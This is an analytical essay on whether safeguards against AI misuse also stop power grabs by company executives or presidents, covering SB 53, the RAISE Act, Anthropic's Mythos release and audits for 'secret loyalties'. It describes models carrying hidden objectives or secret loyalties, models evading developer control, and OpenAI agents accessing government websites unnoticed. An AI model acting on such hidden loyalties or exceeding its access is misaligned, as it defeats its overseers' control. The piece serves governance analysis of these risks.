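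**Requiring approval from several people** makes it harder for one person to act alone. Shah and colleagues' limits on solo access to model weights are one example. *AI Behind Closed Doors* goes further, proposing that each company have both a team that monitors internal use and a board that supervises decisions about it. For armed forces, Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person be able to direct enough AI systems to stage a coup.

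How well this works depends on who appoints and can dismiss the people who must approve. If a chief executive can dismiss them, he can replace anyone who objects, though the dismissals might alert others. A president who needs two ministers' signatures has similar control if he appoints the ministers. Requiring approval from a committee that includes opposition legislators would be much harder to get around, but it would slow decisions in a war, and a president might use that as a reason to suspend the requirement.

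**Outside auditors** are the newest proposal to gain official support. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of large AI companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House, a voluntary agreement that President Trump also signed. According to Görgen, it encourages companies to adopt internal controls during training, set up a team to prevent unintended intrusions by their AI, and hire an external auditor who reports to an independent committee. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month.

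Outsiders can find things that a company misses. In mid-2026, OpenAI's agents accessed the websites of two US government bodies without the company noticing. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found the intrusions. An auditor with good access to a company's internal systems might also find an unmonitored copy of a model or signs of a secret loyalty.

The auditor would then have to tell someone able to act. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the "independent committee" is each company's own board of directors. No public authority receives the reports, and the signatories described the commitment as only "morally binding". Reporting to the board could still work against a chief executive whose board is willing to dismiss him, but it offers little protection if he controls the board or the directors approve of his actions. The accord's emphasis on unintended intrusions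 also suggests that auditors will mostly look for AI systems that escape control, and may never examine what executives do with systems that obey them.

The accord is even less suited to screening a president. It covers what companies do, and Trump said that the Justice Department and the FBI would handle any regulatory issues. Both are part of the executive branch. They might investigate a company's chief executive who was plotting against the government, but would be much less likely to investigate one who was helping it.

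Logs, refusals and tests are all familiar safeguards against misuse, as a defender of the misuse view can fairly point out. Improving them for a stranger means catching more harmful requests. But a monitor could become twice as accurate and still be no more useful against a chief executive who decides whether it runs, so making these safeguards work on him means taking control of them away from him.

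Powerful people would have to agree to give up that control, and Davidson and colleagues think they have good reason to. Before anyone knows who will be in a position to seize power, even a president or a chief executive should prefer rules that stop everyone from doing so, because a rival might end up in that position. The argument is strongest while several companies and parties are evenly matched, and much weaker for a leader who thinks he is ahead.

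If leaders do agree, they still have to decide who keeps the logs and receives the audits. A government can restrain a company, and to some extent a company can restrain a government, but neither will do so if they are allied. Davidson and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. A legislature with its own engineers and a legal right to the audit reports could examine both partners, and neither could dismiss the legislature without a much more public fight.

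## Harm counted in lost control instead of deaths and damage

A legislature that reads AI companies' risk reports will learn mainly about the harms the companies must report. California and New York define the most serious of these harms by deaths, injuries and property damage. A president could end free elections without causing any of these. The objection is that a bloodless power grab might never trigger the strictest safeguards, even if they work perfectly against terrorists. This is another problem for premise 4, because strengthening a safeguard doesn't help if it is never triggered.

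### What the rules count as catastrophic

California's SB 53 requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing "catastrophic risk". Most of the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Under the definition in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, a risk is catastrophic only if a model could contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

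- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

This list probably excludes more power grabs than the numerical thresholds do. If a president ordered robot soldiers to fire on a crowd and they killed 1,000 people, the death toll would be twenty times the threshold. Yet this probably wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because the president was supervising the robots and they never escaped his control. The more closely a leader directs his AI, the less likely the law is to cover what he does with it. SB 53 also exempts "lawful activity of the federal government",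 and a president would claim that his orders were lawful.

SB 53 would cover some power grabs. For example, it could cover the cyberattack in Davidson and colleagues' backsliding scenario if the model carried out the attack by itself and caused more than $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the company's controls, even if no one is hurt. A model secretly loyal to the chief executive might deceive the rest of the company this way. But the deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, so the law's definition of catastrophic risk still applies.

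New York's RAISE Act copies California's definition almost word for word. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) says it will take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* excludes falls in share prices from property damage, so a market crash after a coup wouldn't count towards the billion dollars. It also defines a developer as a nongovernmental person or group, so a government agency that trained its own models would have no duties under it.

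Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Its guidance on which risks count as systemic, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of money. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control here means "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", so it doesn't cover citizens who lose control of their government.

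Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, guided by a list of examples that includes risks to democratic processes and "risks from concentration of power". Neither American definition mentions either risk. The code's guidance also suits power grabs well because it treats a risk as more likely to be systemic if the harm is hard to reverse, or if a few people could cause disproportionate damage. But the developer decides which of these further risks go on its final list, and a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, which a coup on another continent might not have.

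Company policies vary more. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes catastrophic risks as the most severe potential harms from AI, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It gives no numbers, and Anthropic addresses SB 53's narrower definition in separate documents. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that could automate the work of top research teams, partly because fast progress might cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". That phrase seems to refer more to power between countries than within one.

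At the same threshold, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer restrict what insiders can do with its models, "up to and including the company's CEO". This is good evidence for the misuse view, because it applies a safeguard against misuse to someone already in power. However, Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. The restriction is also meant to prevent "catastrophic harm", and it is unclear whether a bloodless coup in one country would count.

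The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a much higher bar than California did. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google's threshold for cyberattacks refers to harm on a severe scale, which might include political harm, but only if a cyberattack causes it.

The American laws resemble the company policies because they were partly based on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Those frameworks mostly covered weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control, and the two states adopted much the same list.

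### Sixty deaths and a cancelled election

Suppose terrorists make a nerve agent with expert-level help from an AI model and release it in a railway station, killing sixty people. In another country, an elected president carries out a self-coup, seizing powers the constitution denies him. His staff use AI to identify officials who might resist, watch the opposition and draft emergency decrees. He then postpones the next election indefinitely. Nobody dies, and property damage is trivial.

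| Text | Nerve-agent attack | Self-coup |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic. It kills more than 50 people, and the model helped make a chemical weapon. | Not catastrophic. It causes no deaths and little damage, and it happens in none of the three listed ways. |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same as in California. | The same as in California. |
| EU code of practice | Falls under one of the four risks that signatories always assess. | Signatories must consider concentration of power, but may decide that it isn't a systemic risk for their model. |
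| Anthropic's policy | Help with chemical weapons has its own threshold, if the damage could be catastrophic. | Unclear. It might count if it destabilised other countries too. |

By OpenAI's 2025 figures, neither event would be severe, since even the attack kills far fewer than thousands of people.

SB 53 covers a few specific dangers and leaves the rest to other laws. If the terrorists had used the model to build an ordinary bomb, 60 deaths wouldn't have made the risk catastrophic under SB 53, because conventional explosives aren't on its list. A self-coup isn't on the list either, but it is already illegal in most democracies, so it would be unfair to conclude that California's legislators think elections matter less than 60 lives.

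Counting deaths and dollars also makes it easier for a developer to know what it has to report. Under the RAISE Act, a developer will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones. It can usually find out how many people died in an attack, but it may be much less sure whether a country's elections have ended, especially if the president insists that they are only postponed.

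The definition of severe harm affects what safeguards are designed to detect, as well as when they switch on, because many safeguards target a particular danger. Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological weapons, for example, include classifiers that screen for requests about those weapons, and such a classifier is not designed to flag a request for a list of disloyal officials. A defender of the misuse view could argue that the thresholds hardly matter, because any model good enough to help seize a country would be good enough to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, so the safeguards would already be on. That argument holds for some safeguards, such as security for model weights, which makes a model harder to steal whatever the thief wants it for.

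### What 272 experts thought

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) measured harm more broadly in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place in September, October and November 2025.

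For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Each level had examples for ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and damage to democratic norms:

| Level | Physical harm | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|
| 2, minor | Injuries but no deaths | Election interference and widespread misinformation |
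| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

On this scale the nerve-agent attack is a level 3 harm. The self-coup is probably level 4, and would reach level 5 if the president's rule became locked in. This reverses the order in SB 53, where only the attack is catastrophic.

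Experts rated "power centralization" almost as severe as weapons and cyberattacks, with a mean of 3.47 out of 5 compared with 3.49. They put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 18.0% for power centralization and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks if governments and companies carried on as usual. With "pragmatic", cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, those figures fell to 11% and 12%. The difference between the two risks is too small to mean much, since the 95% confidence intervals for the first pair of percentages overlap (12.1% to 24.8% and 15.1% to 27.5%).

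These results are good evidence that experts who measure harm broadly consider concentrated power about as serious as the dangers that existing thresholds cover. They are weaker evidence about power grabs, because the category's full name is "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" and its description includes growing inequality. The survey can't distinguish an expert who feared a coup from one who predicted catastrophe because AI would make a few companies enormously rich while costing other people more than $100 billion, without anyone seizing control.

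The scale is also uncertain, since Saeri and colleagues doubt that the examples at each level are equally bad. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million, the death toll listed at the same level. If so, the scale understates the harm of a permanent dictatorship. Whether it does is a judgement about values, which a survey of AI experts cannot settle.

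The percentages may also be unreliable. Only the 80 of 272 experts who claimed expertise in power centralization could rate its severity. Specialists in a risk may be unusually worried about it, and Saeri and colleagues note that they often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. But when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, power centralization came second, with 23.5% choosing it, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

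The fall from 18% to 11% doesn't show that misuse safeguards work on power grabs. Saeri and colleagues didn't define "pragmatic" efforts, so one expert may have imagined better monitoring while another imagined breaking up large companies. They also didn't ask which measures would work. In their view, model-level safeguards can't resolve the structural causes of the risks that stayed above 10%, such as commercial and political power reinforcing each other. They look instead to competition policy, labour protections and governance, which go well beyond premise 4.

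### How to measure lost control

Lost control can be measured, though less easily than deaths. Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration by three conditions: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Power here means the ability to get the outcomes one wants, even when others resist.

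The president's self-coup meets the first condition if he couldn't have replaced so many officials without AI. It meets the second within his own country. Whether it meets the third depends on what happens next. If the army refuses his orders and the election takes place three months late, he has done serious harm, but he hasn't entrenched himself.

Stead and Hobbs designed their definition for the worst outcomes, which they describe as global. A threshold based on it would exclude many power grabs, much as OpenAI's threshold of thousands of casualties excludes most terrorist attacks. It would also trigger safeguards too late, when nobody could reverse the takeover. The three conditions are more useful as things to look for early than as a test for when to act.

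One early sign is that a ruler needs the cooperation of fewer people. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have always depended on a ruling coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn against them. Company leaders have similarly depended on boards and senior executives. Ordinary people have also had influence, because rulers needed their labour and military service. AI could make leaders less dependent on all of these groups.

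Suppose a president needs the cooperation of 2,000 police officers, 50 prosecutors and 20 judges to arrest 10,000 opponents. If AI systems could find the opponents, prepare the charges and direct drones to detain them, he might need only 40 technicians and the same 20 judges. The number of people who must cooperate would fall from 2,070 to 60, a drop of 97%, before anyone had been arrested or killed.

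A simple count can mislead, though. Twenty judges whom the president can't dismiss may be a stronger check on him than 2,000 officers who fear for their jobs. A better measure would also account for how independent these people are and how quickly he could replace anyone who refused. Developers would have to apply it to a particular government, not only to a model.

Harm counted as lost control is harder to build into the capability tests that developers already use. A developer can treat the ability to help make a nerve agent as a warning sign because very few customers need it, but almost every customer wants AI that can do office work. A threshold for models that could replace large numbers of officials would therefore cover nearly every useful model, and the developer would still have to ask who was using the model and for what.

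A second measure is reversibility, meaning who could still undo a change, by what means, and how quickly. The attack is more irreversible in one sense, because the 60 people killed in the railway station can't be brought back. But the survivors can still vote, investigate the attack and change the law. Everyone survives the self-coup, but they may have lost the means to correct later mistakes, including deadly ones.

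*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* applies a similar test to humanity as a whole. It distinguishes permanent disempowerment from extinction, and says the former could happen while people remained alive and even prosperous. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence. Handing decisions to AI isn't enough by itself, because people may still be able to overrule or replace the systems.

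In the past, some of those ways didn't depend on anyone's courage. Dictators died, values changed, and rival countries grew stronger. Stead and Hobbs warn that AI could weaken these too, for example if the systems running a government kept enforcing a leader's values after his death. Such predictions are much less certain than a death toll, so a practical threshold might use something easier to observe, such as a cancelled election or a decline that V-Dem would count as autocratization. V-Dem's index is too slow to warn a developer, but it could help check the developer's predictions.

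### Widening the definition of misuse

A defender of the misuse view can answer much of this by pointing out that misuse has never been limited to mass death. The classification that Saeri and colleagues used puts fraud, malicious surveillance and the manipulation of politics under "malicious actors & misuse", and most of these harms kill nobody. Companies ban them in ordinary usage policies, with no threshold of 50 deaths. Anthropic says that its policy on catastrophic risks is only one part of its approach to safety, and that its usage policy addresses other concerns. A model trained to refuse election fraud should refuse even if the fraud would cost less than $1 billion.

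This successfully defends the classification claim. A bloodless coup can still be misuse, and the thresholds in SB 53 were never meant to define the word. However, the same classification lists power centralization under a different heading, "socioeconomic & environmental harm", alongside unemployment and competition between AI developers. So even people who count political manipulation as misuse don't always count the concentration of power that may result.

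The reply is less successful as a defence of the sufficiency claim. Rules against fraud rely partly on victims noticing that their money is gone and complaining to a bank or the police. People who lose political control may not notice for years, and by then the police may answer to the person responsible. Usage policies also lack some of the safeguards that apply to catastrophic risks. SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to explain how they use outside experts to assess catastrophic risks, but has no such requirement for harms below its threshold. If power grabs are still classed with ordinary fraud, developers will face lighter requirements for them even though they are far more dangerous.

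The obvious remedy is to change the thresholds, which legislators already do. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final law lowered it to more than 50. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. From 2028, the office that enforces the RAISE Act must report each year on any changes it recommends to the law. California's yearly review covers only the definitions of "frontier model" and of two kinds of developer, not the definition of "catastrophic risk". The legislature could still amend that definition at any time.

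Lowering the numbers wouldn't help, since even a threshold of one death would miss the self-coup. Legislators would have to add a new kind of harm, such as the loss of competitive elections, and a new way for it to happen, such as helping someone seize power illegally. Developers would then need tests for that harm and people qualified to judge it. A defender could still call all of this misuse, but would be conceding most of the objection, because power grabs would then have their own definition, threshold and tests.

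It would also have to address the exemption for lawful federal activity. If the exemption stayed, a president could avoid the new rule as long as his actions were lawful, or nobody was willing to say they weren't. If legislators removed it, a state emergency agency could have to decide whether the president was carrying out a coup.

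## Whether one set of safeguards can cover both outsiders and incumbents

A defender of the misuse view can accept separate thresholds for power grabs and still hold that those thresholds should trigger the same safeguards that stop terrorists. This position rests on premise 3, that one set of safeguards can handle all risks of the same kind. Google DeepMind's reason for grouping risks is a fair test of that premise.

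Shah and colleagues group together risks that developers can address "through similar mitigation strategies". They sort risks by abstract features, such as who has bad intentions, rather than by subject, such as cyberattacks, because stopping a malicious person requires very different measures from stopping a malicious AI.

By this standard, outsiders and incumbents belong together if roughly the same measures reduce the risk from both. They would still belong together if incumbents needed a few extra measures, since even two outsiders may need different ones. A filter for questions about pathogens, for example, doesn't stop phishing. A measure that kept terrorists out but also made a power grab easier would be a more serious problem, because a developer couldn't fix it by adding more measures.

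### Safeguards that work on both

Trained refusals and logging work on a general as well as a terrorist, as long as the general doesn't control them. Some AI research, such as training a model without safeguards in order to test it, could be innocent or harmful. Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help with such work by default, while the company logs each request and later checks it against the person's official duties. Projects that use a lot of computing power would need approval from more people. The same log could expose an intruder using a stolen staff account.

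Security that protects model weights from thieves can also limit executives if it is strict enough. For example, a company can compute a digital fingerprint of a model right after training and keep copies of the fingerprint in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if the weights change, so anyone with a copy can later confirm that no one, whether a foreign hacker or the chief executive, has altered the model. The fingerprint doesn't help if someone inserted a secret loyalty before training finished.

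Developers could also try to remove a dangerous capability from a model, so that an executive could not recover it by stripping out the refusals. Shah and colleagues call this ideal but say it has remained technically elusive and may damage useful abilities too. Davidson and colleagues suggest the more practical step of no longer keeping versions without safeguards. Staff would make one for a particular test and perhaps delete it afterwards.

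Repairing the systems that attackers would target protects them regardless of who controls the model. A chief executive who wanted to hack the army's drones would face the same repaired software as a terrorist. Repairs are less useful against a president who already commands the drones.

Premise 3 gets real support from these measures. Davidson and colleagues themselves describe their proposals as "continuous with existing technical and governance practices".

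### Safeguards aimed mainly at incumbents

Other measures would do almost nothing to stop an outsider who only has an account. An audit for secret loyalties looks for aims that someone hid in a model during its development. Few outsiders could hide one, although a foreign intelligence service that broke into the company might. These audits need unusually deep access. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective. The teams that could examine the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. Ideally, Davidson and colleagues would also give auditors the training code and a detailed history of changes to it.

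A company can make a secret loyalty much harder to insert by dividing the work of building a model among teams, so that no one person can influence every stage. One team might write the model specification, another the code that turns specifications into training data, and another the data for a particular model, while a fourth runs the training. Davidson and colleagues want different human teams to keep control of these stages even after AI can do all the work.

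They recommend that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, but this protects an army only if the suppliers don't all build on one company's models. Otherwise, a secret loyalty in those models could end up in every robot. They also propose a remote off-switch that people control and that doesn't rely on the AI's judgement. More speculatively, they suggest banning autonomous weapons from firing on citizens at home, so human soldiers would have to respond to any domestic uprising.

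Legislative oversight also mainly checks incumbents. Davidson and colleagues propose giving legislators from all major parties information about AI capabilities and their use, and having both the legislature and the executive supervise military AI research.

A company that ranked safeguards by how many hackers each stopped would put all of these near the bottom and might never build them.

### Dividing authority inside a company

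Davidson and colleagues also want AI companies to divide authority at the top through strong, independent boards. Anthropic is a useful example of how much a company's structure can divide that authority.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore answers to a board whose majority he doesn't choose. But the trust's arrangements can be amended, so this protection is only as strong as the rules for amending them.

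Voting is also slow. The trust can choose directors who would dismiss a chief executive for planting a secret loyalty in a model, but those directors first have to find out about it, and by then the model might be in use across the government. A board needs audits and separate development teams to make its authority effective, and these need to cover senior executives, whom Davidson and colleagues see as the most serious insider threat.

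### Restricting access and sharing it

Some measures help against outsiders but make incumbents more dangerous. If a company restricts a model that can design weapons, fewer terrorists can use it, but the people who still have it gain an advantage over everyone else. If the company shares the model widely, no small group has exclusive access, but terrorists may get it too.

Hendrycks and colleagues described this conflict in 2023. They warned that governments afraid of AI-assisted terrorism might watch citizens intensely and keep AI "in the hands of a trusted minority", which could lead to an entrenched totalitarian regime. They called this "top-down" misuse, as opposed to "bottom-up" misuse by citizens, and concluded that societies need a balance in both access to AI and surveillance powers. They thought extremely dangerous systems should ideally either not exist or be subject to a democratically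 accountable body.

Davidson and colleagues analyse the conflict by how many parties have access to a dangerous capability. They strongly advise against giving it to only one. Giving it to nobody avoids both risks unless someone gets around the safeguards, since that person would then have exclusive access. For capabilities too dangerous to publish, they recommend giving access to several trusted bodies, which would also monitor how the capability is used. These might include the company's board, many of its employees, auditors, regulators, legislators from several parties and trusted foreign governments. Each should get the same level of access as the head of state and the company's executives.

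Simple arithmetic shows the appeal of this middle course. Suppose each body with access has probability $p$ of leaking the capability and probability $q$ of going along with a coup, and that the bodies behave independently. With $n$ bodies, the chance of at least one leak is $1-(1-p)^n$, and the chance that every body goes along with the coup is $q^n$. If $p$ is 1% and $q$ is 10%, then:

| Bodies with access | Chance of a leak | Chance that all go along with a coup |
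|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| 200 | 87% | Almost zero |

These probabilities are invented, and assuming that the bodies are independent probably overstates the protection. If a president appoints the heads of four of the five bodies, the protection is closer to that of two independent bodies than five. The choice of bodies can therefore matter more than their number.

The right amount of sharing also depends on the capability. Davidson and colleagues give different advice for four kinds:

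| Capability | Who should have access | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Military | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing development and use | Wide access is dangerous, but so is control by one body |
| Cyber | People securing critical systems first, then a wider group | Defenders need time to repair flaws |
| AI research | Employees from several teams, and auditors | Nobody should be able to create a secret loyalty that others can't detect |
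| Strategy | Usually the public | Wide access is mostly beneficial and prevents one party from gaining an overwhelming advantage |

According to the advice on cyber capabilities, the first defenders to use them within an AI company shouldn't include executives or the staff who do the final stages of training, because these people are well placed to insert secret loyalties into its models. Nobody would need this precaution against outsiders. The advice on strategy also has an exception for extremely persuasive AI, which might be destabilising if everyone had it. And equal access to a model doesn't give people equal power if one of them can run far more copies.

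A similar conflict arises over whether a country should merge its AI companies into one project. Davidson and colleagues accept that a single project could better protect its models from foreign thieves and would face less pressure to race. But no rival would have AI good enough to check its work, and the government and army would depend on it entirely.

The capability-specific advice is sensible, but it is hard to apply when one model has all four capabilities. A company that withholds a general-purpose model because of its hacking skills also withholds the model's skills in strategy and AI research.

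### Anthropic's release of Mythos

Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic decided against a general release. Instead, it gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar models.

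In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose them because an attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

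Supporters of the release can point out that it closely follows Davidson and colleagues' advice to give cyber capabilities to defenders first. Access was also restricted only briefly. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and it released a public version in less than three, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted. That version, Fable 5, used safeguards to limit help with hacking and dangerous biology while leaving most other abilities open to everyone. This is a reasonable way to follow different advice for different capabilities with a single model, as long as the safeguards work.

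The critics mostly objected to who made the decisions. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and OpenAI was vetting defenders similarly. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* grants that Anthropic's choices appear reasonable, but objects that the public had to rely on one company's goodwill because no regulator could have stopped a worse choice. It also mentions reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, so the restriction may not have fully excluded outsiders either.

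The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues more broadly that restricting access concentrates control in a few companies and US agencies while drawing money and attention away from repairing vulnerable systems. It cites an estimate that openly available models are only six to nine months behind the best ones, so any restriction will soon stop hindering attackers. But it concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind. So the disagreement is partly about how long restrictions should last.

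The White House soon asked Anthropic not to give more users access to the model, apparently for fear that it would reach the wrong hands, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The policy writer Leicht suggested that security agencies might also have a less protective motive, since they may know of software flaws that they use for spying and want to learn which ones a new model is about to reveal. The blogger Zvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, thought government control over releases could be right if officials did it well, because defenders badly needed a head start.

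On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which it considered minor. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

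The government relaxed the controls at the end of June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide, but its *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that Mythos 5 came back for a set of US organisations, with the government's approval. An analysis from AEI, an American think tank, concluded that companies' freedom to release models now depended on standards "devised in secret and enforced through discretionary executive power".

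None of these critics showed that Anthropic or the White House was planning a power grab, and access for around 200 organisations is far from the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues most. But the restriction, a safeguard against hackers, also gave one company the power to choose who could defend themselves with the best available model. The government then showed that it could take the model away from all of those organisations in an evening, through an order that didn't bar Anthropic's American staff.

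Sharing the decision would help with this more than adding users would. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together public and private organisations might eventually be the best home for its large-scale cybersecurity work. In October it instead expanded its own verification programme to three levels of access, and it still does the vetting. It also keeps data on Mythos use for 30 days by default to check for misuse, but this gives customers no way to monitor Anthropic.

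### When one company pulls far ahead

Anthropic expected its lead with Mythos to last months. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that a lead of a few months could become far more dangerous once AI greatly speeds up AI research, because the same lead in time would mean a much larger lead in ability.

Suppose the leading company is $L$ months ahead and its AI's ability, on some suitable scale, doubles every $d$ months. Its AI is then $2^{L/d}$ times as capable as its rival's. With a three-month lead and a doubling every year, the ratio is about 1.2, a gap that a rival could probably tolerate. If ability doubles every month, the same lead gives a ratio of 8. Cotra's argument depends heavily on progress becoming this fast, and nobody knows whether it will.

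If one company's AI pulls far ahead, other companies' AI might no longer protect anyone from it. Police and armed forces would have to rely on the leading company's AI to defend themselves against that same AI, which would be disastrous if it was loyal to the chief executive. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened even the US military. The same restriction that kept the AI from terrorists would then make the company dangerous.

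Cotra considers two remedies. The first would require companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it. This would prevent a secret lead, but in April 2026 it would have forced Anthropic either to sell Mythos Preview to anyone or to stop using it. Limiting sales to vetted buyers would be safer but would require someone to vet them. The second remedy is to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive to secretly train them otherwise. This doesn't require giving hackers access to the models. Both remedies need an outside party to verify that companies comply.

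She is less confident about trying to keep several companies level. A close race leaves each company less time to make its AI safe, so this measure against power grabs could increase the risk from misalignment. One reader, Linch, replied that governments would more likely nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, before any company could overpower them. Nationalisation would address the risk of a chief executive becoming too powerful, but the executive branch might then control both the most capable AI and the values its builders train into it.

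### Misuse with two subtypes

A defender of the misuse view can accept all of this and keep a single category. Burning wood and burning oil are both fires, even though water puts out the first and spreads the second. Misuse could likewise have one subtype for outsiders and another for incumbents, each with its own safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues' distinction between "bottom-up" and "top-down" misuse already comes close to this.

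Safeguards can conflict even when every adversary is an outsider. Sharing a model that finds software flaws helps hospitals fix their systems but also helps criminals attack them. So a conflict over access doesn't prove that power grabs are different in kind from misuse.

Keeping the subtypes together may also lead to better decisions. If one team handled terrorists and another handled power grabs, the first would tend to recommend restricting a model and the second sharing it. A team responsible for both could compare the risks and look for a middle course, such as giving access to several bodies that don't answer to the same person.

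This is a good defence of the classification claim, but accepting it means giving up the sufficiency claim. Guarding against the incumbent subtype requires divided authority, legislative oversight and audits for secret loyalties, which aren't stronger versions of the measures used against outsiders. Tightening one of those measures, restricted access, can make a power grab easier. Calling everything on both lists "misuse safeguards" would make premise 3 true only by definition.

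The subtypes would also have to affect what developers do. Before restricting access to the next model like Mythos Preview, a company would need to estimate how many attackers this would keep out and for how long, as it presumably does now. It would also need to ask who would still have access, whether those people could check one another, and who outside the company could end the restriction.
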